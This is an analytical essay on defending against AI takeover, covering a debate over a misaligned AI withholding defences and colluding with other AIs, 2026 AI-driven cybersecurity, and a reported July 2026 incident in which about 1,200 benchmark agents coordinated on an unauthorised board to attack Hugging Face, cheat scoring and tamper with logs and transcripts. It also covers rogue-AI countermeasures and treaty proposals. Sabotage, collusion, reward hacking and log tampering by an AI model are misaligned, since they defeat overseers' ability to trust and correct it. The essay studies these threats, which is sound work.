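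After the metal detectors arrived, there were fewer hijackings but more kidnappings, assassinations, and sieges in which attackers held hostages inside a building. When the United States fortified its embassies, sieges became less common and assassinations more common in the long run. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains that attackers began to target American diplomats outside the embassy grounds.

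The clearest figures on the size of the shift come from a 2006 review that pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention measures, reports that security reduced hijackings by about 6 per period, while other attacks rose by about 6.8. The review found no statistically significant change in the total number of attacks. The five studies aren't five independent confirmations, because four of them used data from within the same two decades. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, similarly describes a one-for-one switch to operations such as kidnapping.

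A defence can reduce harm without reducing the number of attacks. If it pushed a hostile AI from a route that could kill everyone to one that could kill a million, it would be an enormous success. In the 1970s, however, the detectors may have increased the harm by pushing attackers from hijackings to kidnappings, which caused more casualties according to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler.

Hijackings became more common again between 1978 and 1981, after some people had found ways around the detectors. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that defenders must keep updating their barriers.

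Enders and Sandler also found some effects in the opposite direction. The metal detectors reduced attacks on diplomats, whom they weren't installed to protect. Some kinds of attack seem to go together, perhaps because they need the same people or equipment, so a defence against one can also reduce another. Defenders against AI would benefit from looking for such links. For example, making it harder for an AI to rent computers anonymously might hinder many different plans.

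If a superintelligence had several good options, it would probably switch between them at least as readily as a terrorist group, because it would be better at comparing them. Terrorists had good alternatives to hijacking, since a kidnapping can also produce a ransom, the release of prisoners and plenty of publicity. An AI's alternatives might differ much more in how well they serve its goal. A group that wants attention can settle for a smaller attack, but an AI that wants lasting control of the world gains little from a plan that falls short, and may lose everything by revealing itself.

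The data also cover hundreds of attacks by many groups over twenty years, so an average per period is meaningful. After 1973, governments could watch the pattern of attacks change and respond to it. An AI takeover might happen only once, which would leave them no such pattern to watch.

The most important difference is that kidnapping and assassination were already familiar in 1973. The attackers moved from a guarded item on the list to unguarded ones, as they do in the example when defenders close two known routes and leave the third open. Their behaviour is good evidence against guarding one route at a time. It is little help in estimating the number the two sides disagree about, because the attackers didn't need to invent a new method.

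## Whether defenders can keep pace

Even a defence against the right attack route must be ready before the attack. Buterin assumes that technology which strengthens an attacker will also reach defenders in time. The researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Kokotajlo debated this in July 2025, in the comments on Kokotajlo's post of Buterin's reply to AI 2027. Davidson was the most hopeful and Kokotajlo the least, while Finnveden sided with each at times. They mostly assumed the scenario's setting, in which a company called OpenBrain leads the field and its managers trust its superhuman AI, which is secretly misaligned.

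### Holding back the defences that matter

Abram Demski had warned that a misaligned AI could leave out the defences that mattered. Davidson thought this would risk exposing the AI, because people might notice that it had missed an idea it should have had and train it to stop holding back, which might even remove the misalignment. He suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for 50 of their own. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be some evidence that the AI was withholding ideas.

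Kokotajlo replied that such a gap proves little to people who don't already agree on what should fill it. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would be developing better corporate governance and lobbying to make it mandatory. He thinks they aren't, yet few people take this as proof of bad intentions. A hostile AI could likewise fund many defensive projects for show and neglect only the ones that would work.

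Finnveden thought the effect of pressure depended on who applied it. A few charities couldn't change OpenAI's behaviour, but the US government and most of civil society together probably could, and a company has similar power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

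By the end they disagreed much more about whether the people in charge would check than about what an AI could hide. Davidson himself doubted that OpenBrain would make the effort. His check also works only for ideas that human experts can think of. If ten defences would matter and the experts would think of four, the AI could leave out the other six without being caught. But it would have to hand over the four, and those might make an attack much harder. The company would also need to test whatever the AI designed, which is fairly easy for an air filter and very hard for a large computer program.

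### A six-month lead

Suppose a second company has an AI that people can trust, but it is six months behind the leading AI. Kokotajlo fears that the trusted AI would lose, because the leading AI might think of a strategy it had missed or find a way to sabotage its preparations. Davidson thinks a six-month gap would be fine, because building physical infrastructure takes years, and so would a takeover.

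Each answer fits a different kind of contest. If AI has made research ten times faster, a six-month gap equals five years of progress at the old pace. In a hacking contest that lasts a few days, the defender would be like someone protecting a network in 2026 with tools from 2021. A six-month delay can matter less when the contest depends on construction. If the attacker needs three years to build enough robots and factories to win by force, and the defender needs two years to fit buildings with filters and sensors, a defender who starts six months late still finishes six months before the attacker.

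The leading AI could avoid this slow race by preventing the defender from building anything. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that nearly everyone who might have made the filters works for the same few AIs. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader. But he expects that a company that took the trouble to align its AI would fall more than three months behind as a result, so the trustworthy AI would probably not be among the leaders.

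Davidson concluded that if a slightly weaker AI can still protect people, the world is much safer when even one company solves alignment, and governments have a reason not to merge all AI companies into a single national project.

Even good defences might only postpone defeat. Kokotajlo agrees that they could prevent a sudden, total victory, but points out that France, for example, could have a power grid AI can't hack and still be unable to beat an army of robots built in American and Chinese factories. Finnveden raises the possibility that the US government would buy its military AI from several companies, so that no single AI commanded all of it. Kokotajlo thinks the government could do this but wouldn't, because it would slow the country down in a race with China and because officials would already believe that OpenBrain's AI was safe.

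### Whether hostile AIs would stick together

Buying AIs from several companies helps only if the AIs don't side with one another. Finnveden expected misaligned AIs to side with one another, but Davidson asked why they would prefer each other to people. One defector could expose the rest, and people can make offers openly, with courts and contracts that make their promises more believable. An AI that plots to lie and break the law gives its partners little reason to trust it, and Davidson compared such AIs to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win.

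Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people can't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they couldn't enforce it or check that the AI was keeping to it. If the AI gave them tools for checking, it would rig them. This objection is strong against a deal in which the AI promises to behave well forever, but weaker if the AI reports the plot first and people reward it afterwards. They would still have to judge whether the report was true, and Finnveden thinks that at some level of AI ability they probably couldn't. Davidson hoped for simpler evidence, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's computers.

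Whether a deal is attractive depends on how much the AI wants. On a scale from 0 for total defeat to 100 for complete control, an AI that a modest share would nearly satisfy might score a third of the world's resources at 95 and one per cent at 90. If it could join a plot with a 90% chance of winning it a third, the plot would be worth 0.9 × 95, or 85.5. An offer of one per cent would be better only if the AI were more than 95% sure that people would keep their promise. If stronger defences cut the plot's chance of success to 50%, the plot would be worth only 47.5, and the AI would need to be about 53% sure. Stronger defences therefore make deals easier to strike, even if they couldn't stop an attack by themselves.

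An AI that always wanted more would hold out for a much larger share, and Finnveden doubts that humanity would credibly offer one. He puts the chance that people would make such an offer below 50%, even if it would prevent a takeover, but he favours trying.

### Attack and defence in the past

Yudkowsky's objection that people seldom build a defence before the first harm applies to every version of this argument. Optimists answer that defenders have generally caught up eventually. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and criminals' phones now have more computing power than large companies once owned, yet criminals haven't overrun the internet. The rate of war deaths shows no clear trend between 1400 and 2013, despite gunpowder, aircraft and nuclear weapons. This may be because attackers have things to defend too. Hackers' own computers can be hacked, and invaders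 have to hold the territory they take.

But the rate of deaths in war depends on politics as well as weapons, so it can stay level while the advantage shifts between attackers and defenders. Cannon made castle walls far less useful, and machine guns and barbed wire later helped the defenders in the First World War. One determined person can also kill far more people than before. And if attackers gained a large advantage for eighteen months and then lost it, a long-run average over six centuries would barely change, but a superintelligence might be able to cause a catastrophe in that time.

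Friendly AIs would have a further handicap because their owners have to obey the law. A hostile AI could break into computers without permission, while a friendly one would normally need the owner's consent or police authority to enter those computers and remove the hostile AI. The friendly AI would have some advantages, including legal access to money and computers, help from governments, and public trust. These would be worth less if the contest moved faster than courts and governments could act.

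### Software security in 2026

Cybersecurity is the best available test of whether defenders can keep pace, because in 2026 AI became extremely good at both attacking and defending software. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. The company gave defenders access first instead of releasing the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its strong security.

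This is a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's objection. People started the defensive work before anyone had used a model this capable for a major attack, but only after the dangerous model existed.

In *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published in May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, and they had repaired 75. The count was early, because maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details, and it missed some unannounced repairs. But several maintainers said they couldn't cope, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

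Organisations repairing their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and companies using a publicly available Anthropic model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

An attacker may need only one opening, so a defender has to close nearly all of them. If a program has 20 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and each has an independent 90% chance of being repaired in time, the chance that all 20 are repaired in time is only about 12%.

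The defenders' head start depended partly on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that it was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 major organisations recorded more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025, but they were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws.

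The defenders therefore had roughly the lead that Kokotajlo and Davidson had argued about. It let them find many flaws quickly, but they couldn't repair them nearly as fast. This supports Davidson's view that putting a technology to use takes much longer than inventing it. Here, though, the delay hurt the defenders, because an attacker can use a flaw the day they discover it, while a repair does nothing until thousands of separate organisations have installed it.

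The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This fits Buterin's hope that developers can eventually run short of bugs to fix, although a more capable model might find flaws that all of these tools missed.

### The cost of hurrying

Software repairs can also cause outages. In October 2026, the authorities urged organisations to update PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, after AI helped find serious flaws in it. On 17 November, a network that the National Security Agency uses for classified information went down. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP repairs, after which some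 systems did "not come back up".

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration had failures in the same week. The government said it had no sign that the failures were connected or deliberate, and Microsoft said that AI didn't cause its outage. It would therefore be a mistake to blame all of them on AI or on hurried security work.

The National Security Agency's case still shows a problem that gets worse as attackers speed up. Testing a repair for two weeks leaves the flaw open for that long, but skipping the tests may take down the system. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues interviewed, said that AI isn't quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. If that stays true, defenders will have to choose between these two risks more and more often.

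### What this test leaves out

The attackers in 2026 were mostly people, and even the best models had limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategists' expectations. He thinks AI will weaken the reasons for this, though some more than others.

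Software is unusually easy to change. A developer can distribute a fix worldwide in an afternoon, which nobody can do with an air filter or a vaccine. If defenders struggle to keep up with attackers in software, they will probably find it harder in biology.

The biggest difference is that in 2026 the most capable AI was working for the defenders. Its developer warned them about what it could do, as Anthropic and OpenAI did again in December over weaknesses in cryptography. The defenders could also reasonably assume that the model was reporting whatever it found. If a superintelligence were misaligned, they would have neither the warning nor an honest assistant. The experience of 2026 is therefore good evidence about how quickly people can install repairs, but much weaker evidence about the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Davidson over withheld defences.

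### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant to that disagreement, because AI agents carried it out. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and each was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had authorised.

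Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

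Hundreds of agents cooperated even though their developer had tried to keep them apart, which makes Finnveden's worry about hostile AIs more plausible. But these agents came from one company and were all taking the same test, so they had every reason to pursue the same goal, whereas AIs from rival companies might have different goals. And about 500 of the agents used the board without joining the attack.

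The investigation casts doubt on Davidson's hope that people could convict a hostile AI on simple evidence. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so a transcript alone doesn't prove what an agent did. If AI systems far short of superintelligence can confuse the record this much while trying to raise a test score, people will need records that the AI can't write to.

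In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators offers the personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last, because an AI better at judging its chances might not reveal itself over something so trivial. If no similar incident occurs in the next few years, developers may have fixed the problem, or their systems may have become more careful about revealing themselves.

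### If the defences fail

RAND asked officials and analysts what they would do once a rogue AI was loose. Smith and colleagues ran the "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Seven of the 50 participants were current or former principals, the most senior level of government official. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's national security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

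The participants' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A government can't easily do both, and if it spent a week on the wrong response, the AI would keep spreading. Some measures made sense either way, such as protecting military communications and cutting off data centres that the attacker might have taken over. The participants also wanted a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency, which would have to be in place beforehand.

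In all four runs, participants wanted to strike back at the AI but didn't know how. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. That judgement depends heavily on the scenario, in which the AI had already spread through systems everywhere by the time anyone identified it, so the exercises are better evidence of what the US government lacks than of how such a conflict would end.

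The participants' ideas for striking back ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three of the most drastic options, choosing ones that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and quickly.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. The walls of a data centre might protect the AI's computers while the electricity grid that people depend on collapsed.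 The explosions would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. The United States might be able to disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because American organisations run most of its top level. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

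The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could compete with it for computing power, and others could find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, but it is highly speculative. A program that people keep under tight control may be too restricted to beat an opponent with no restrictions, and a program with fewer restrictions might become a second rogue AI. People would have one advantage, because they could give their program whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

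Vermeer suggests combining the three, starting with the hunting programs, then shutting down the internet, and using the electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort, but he doubts that even this would be enough. He expects more from fast local and national responses that governments have planned together. His review deliberately left these out, along with simpler steps such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Such measures might well stop an AI that had reached only a few places.

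Vermeer had argued earlier in 2025 against shutting down AI development as a precaution. His review doesn't return to that question, but it concludes that if people have no effective way to end such a crisis, they must prevent it from starting. He lists halting development as one possible means, alongside alignment research and using other AIs as guardrails, but doesn't judge which would work best.

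## Whether development can be prevented, and at what cost

A ban on superintelligence protects people only if every country that could build superintelligence obeys the ban, or if the other countries can stop those that don't. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that sets out in fifteen articles what this would require.

### What a treaty would have to cover

The United States and China would lead as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only unanimously. A technical body below it would set detailed limits and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow, partly because only members could own AI chips in large numbers. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next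 country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The main limit is on the amount of arithmetic that developers use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

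The upper limit on computing power for training is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the frontier in August 2025. People could go on using existing models but couldn't train them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for cheating. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult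 to find.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns. At declared sites, inspectors could use cameras and measure power consumption. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

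Better methods could undermine all these limits. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do in nine days what now takes them two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training of general-purpose models and into better AI chips, though not research into applications such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

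A member that suspected a secret project could ask for an inspection within 24 hours. Violations would lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on the chips. Members could use force against countries that had never joined. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

The rules have a gap where the stakes are highest, because an inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. China could veto an inspection in China, and the United States could veto one in the United States. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other, and a veto would look suspicious, but the remaining remedies would be sanctions or an attack on a nuclear power.

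### A plan written for 2025

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead in the technology. It would impose costs on industry and financial markets, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the monitoring. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages, beginning with steps such as a joint declaration by the two governments.

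They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it right away, but warned that this could change. They were optimistic partly because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on stopping new training and largely ignore what people did with finished models.

By December 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. If governments adopted the treaty now, inspectors would also have to check what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues say this would be more invasive, and they don't know how hard it would be.

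### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that, even without a treaty, countries will be deterred from trying to dominate others with AI by the fear that rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals might first secretly damage a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres.

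The draft treaty also lets a single member attack data centres if it has credible evidence that someone is breaking the treaty's limits to develop superintelligence. In an emergency, the member could attack without trying sanctions first, but the Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. The simplest form of the sabotage plan has no agreed limits and no such review, so each government would decide for itself when a rival's AI development justified sabotage.

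RAND's objections appear in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Michael Mazarr restates the main ones in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack. The first country to reach superintelligence might be able to block an attack, which would give both a reason to hurry. Each would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the plan's supporters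 acknowledge.

Rehman and his colleagues also question whether a credible threat of sabotage would work. A country loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme itself or a rival destroys it. If it would lose nothing else either way, it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race. They expect governments to spy on rival projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone recommends, so they think it is safer for governments to agree on warnings, gradual steps and ways to check each other's claims. They think the threat of disruption is credible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Even a country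 determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down.

They also propose intervening when a country hands AI research over entirely to AI. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that, which would leave time to act. They add that threats can work without an exact threshold. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

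The comparison with cyberattacks is weak because everyone can see when a power grid has failed, while the share of a company's research that AI does is hidden and rises gradually. A rival would have to distinguish 90% automation from 100%, perhaps within months. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning their plan wouldn't remove the temptation to attack. Their plan is most convincing as a way to make rivals accept inspections, which they describe as the more stable form of deterrence.

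### Preparing for superintelligence without slowing it

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single step letting one country dominate the rest. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient.

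RAND's "Rideout" strategy has a similar aim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States protect the AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or limit its speed. The goal is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to leave future leaders as many options as possible.

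These plans are mainly meant to prevent wars between countries. They offer much less protection if a company loses control of its own superintelligence, and some of the measures could then help the AI. Mazarr suggests hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure so that no enemy can destroy it in one attack, but this would also make the infrastructure harder to shut down. The draft treaty would instead gather chips at sites that inspectors can reach and other countries could disable. Hendrycks and Khoja also want countries to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing for a fight.

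A government that disperses its data centres now may therefore find it harder to join a halt later.

### Whether rivals could both wait

In a mathematical model from RAND, the decision to race depends on how the perceived benefits of being first compare with the perceived risks, though people often assume that a rival will race no matter what. In the bleakest version of such a contest, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

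Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that superintelligence may not fit this pattern, because the winner could die too. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if only country A rushes, 60% if only its rival B rushes, and 10% if both wait. Suppose A values surviving in a world it leads at 100, in a shared world at 80, and in a world B leads at 60, and values extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

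| Score for A | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 72 | 24 |
| A rushes | 50 | 37 |

A does best by doing whatever B does. With these numbers, A should wait if it is more than about 37% sure that B will wait, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But Carlsmith warns that if each government assumes the other will race, both will.

A's leaders must also believe the danger is real. If they thought the chance of extinction was 5% no matter what anyone did, rushing alone would score 95 and waiting together only 76, so they would rush whether or not B did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks such as misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Persuading leaders that they share a risk may therefore matter as much as building technology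 to monitor their rivals.

### American politics in December 2026

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

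According to Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". American policy would be to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls. The summary defines superintelligence broadly, as any system that matches people across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. This might cover some systems that already existed in 2026.

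Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two other proposals that could slow AI development without banning superintelligence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

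Neither had become law by early December. Approval before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released the models involved. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If AI's hacking capabilities kept doubling every five months, as IFP estimates, they would grow about twelvefold in that time.

President Donald Trump resisted calls for more oversight in September, which put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In early November, Reuters reported that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The draft treaty depends on the United States to lead, so it had little prospect of adoption under this policy.

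In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts about 11 kinds of measure. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer questions over several rounds and can reconsider their answers. The experts thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising measures, and ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions among the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. By the last round, they had become more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible.

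The survey is small, and the experts answered in January and February 2025, before AI agents had attacked outside companies. Their doubts about feasibility also partly reflect what politicians will accept, which can change. Carlsmith expects political will to shift as AI affects more people's lives. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money once they took the threat seriously. But the Allies were responding to invasions that everyone could see, whereas a halt would have to come before the disaster.

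### What people would lose by waiting

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, each year of delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that even a perfectly run pause should last a few years at most. This conclusion can hold even if a superintelligence built at the start of the pause would almost certainly kill everyone, because the case for waiting another year depends on how much that year reduces the danger.

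Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of research during a pause removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, far more than the 0.75% of people who die during that year of waiting. After about ten years, another year lowers the risk by less than 0.75 points, so people who care only about those now alive should favor ending the pause.

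People who care mainly about future generations should compare the improvement from a pause with the risk that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future in the meantime. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1% a year, which would justify continuing the pause for almost thirty years. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year for individual deaths, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. At that rate, even the first year wouldn't be worth it.

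These comparisons assume that a safe superintelligence would almost eliminate the other dangers and that research keeps progressing during the pause. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of this research because human researchers are few and slow, so a pause would have to leave researchers with capable models and plenty of chips. Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to gamble on this and want a halt that could last decades. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make people more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects to take more than ten years if it relies on changing biological brains.

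### Who would hold the power

A government powerful enough to stop AI research everywhere could use that power for many other purposes. To be highly confident that nobody was running a secret project, officials would have to monitor people on a scale that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

He is less worried about regulation within one country. An aviation authority can approve aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve models without controlling them. Rival countries have no neutral authority they all trust, so they might merge their work into one huge project, or one country might use overwhelming military power to enforce the rules on the rest. Either way, a few people could end up both deciding who may build advanced AI and controlling the AI itself.

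Scher and colleagues reply that development without a treaty is more dangerous in this respect, because one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. This reply is weaker for people who share their view that developers are not on track to align one, because a superintelligence that nobody can control won't make its builders dictators. Carlsmith suggests reducing the danger by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to publish what they do, and setting an end date for their powers.

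A halt could also give authoritarian countries time to catch up if democracies are ahead when it starts. Restarting development would add to this problem, because international inspectors would have to study the leading country's methods to judge whether its next model was safe, and an inspector could pass those methods to a secret project at home. Countries could prevent such leaks by never approving a new model, but then the halt would have no planned end.

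### Secret projects and stockpiled chips

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. If a leading developer paused while a secret project with a tenth of its computing power kept improving its methods at that rate, the project would catch up in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would take about four and a half years. These improvements would probably come more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI-run research could speed them up.

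Carlsmith concludes that limits on chips could probably hold for at least a few years, particularly if governments tightened them as methods improved. He is much more doubtful that they could hold for decades. But he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research, so a halt that eventually failed could still do a lot of good.

A badly designed pause could lead to a faster race once it ended. Suppose that the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a four-year pause, while training methods became three times as efficient each year. Developers would end the pause with 16 times as many chips, each of which could do 81 times as much useful work. That would multiply their effective computing power by about 1,300, and they might then make years of progress within months.

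The draft treaty is meant to prevent this by letting the Executive Council cap chip production and by restricting research into better methods. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips. A country that broke the treaty might then take a decade or more to build what it needed, but everyone would lose the benefits of running today's AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors, which makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves less time to respond if it collapses.

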